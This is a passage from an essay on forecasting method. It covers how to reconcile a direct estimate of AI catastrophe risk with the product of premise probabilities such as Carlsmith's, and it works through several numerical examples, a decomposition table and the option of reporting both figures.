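None of these experiments averaged a holistic probability with the product of premise probabilities, but they give reason to expect a small gain from doing so if the two figures are about equally reliable. The two kinds of figure were about equally reliable in the experiment by Wright and colleagues on forecasts of compound events.

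### Using the gap to question the premises

A weighted average combines two figures without explaining why they differ. A person can instead ask what they would have to believe for both to be right. Suppose they directly estimate a 20% chance of catastrophe, but they also give a 50% chance that alignment is very hard and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is, which multiply to 10%. The two figures would agree if the chance of catastrophe when alignment is very hard were 40%, if alignment were certain to be very hard, or if there were a 20% chance of catastrophe even when it is not. The person may find one of these easy to accept and the others absurd.

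Carlsmith's premises multiply to 5.1%, and raising any one of them is not enough to match a direct estimate of 20%. Even certainty about the alignment premise would raise the product only to 12.8%. Raising both of the 40% premises, on alignment and on disempowerment, to 79% would close the gap. A 16% chance of catastrophe when at least one premise is false would also close it. Someone who accepts neither change has a reason to lower the 20%.

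The statistician Leonard Savage, whom Lindley and colleagues quote, observed that people resolve inconsistencies by giving up opinions they are unsure of and keeping those they are sure of. The least-squares method can do this only if the person says which opinions they are sure of. If every opinion is assigned the same error, the method changes the premises with the most influence on the total the most, even if the person has excellent evidence for them.

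A person whose two figures disagree may adjust the premises' probabilities until they produce the holistic answer. The agreement between the figures is then no evidence that either is right. One safeguard is to write down both original figures and change a premise's probability only for a reason that would have been convincing if there had been no gap, such as remembering that a company has already deployed a system it knew was unsafe.

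### Splitting the question again or reporting both figures

A second decomposition can help show which figure is the outlier. Lindley and colleagues compare thinking about an event in several ways to taking several bearings on a point, each of which adds precision if it contains some information the others lack.

The person with the 20% and 10% estimates could split the risk by when advanced AI arrives:

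| Arrival of advanced AI | Probability | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 40% | 15% | 6% |
| Later or never | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 16.5% |

The result is closer to the holistic figure, but it supports that figure only weakly, because the estimates of the three risks in the table are also holistic. Whatever inflates the 20% probably inflates them too. A list of the ways humanity could survive would be a better check, because its likely errors are different.

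Reporting both figures avoids averaging them with weights that nobody can justify. An average of 15% could come from estimates of 20% and 10% or from two estimates of 15%, and readers may want to know which. An average would also have hidden how much risk Lifland assigned to routes outside the six premises.

A decision-maker may still need a single number, but the gap between the two estimates often doesn't affect the decision. If a safety measure is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 2%, estimates of 10% and 20% both justify it. If it is worthwhile only above 15%, the decision depends on how the decision-maker combines the estimates, and examining the premise that accounts for most of the gap is more useful than deliberating over how to combine them.
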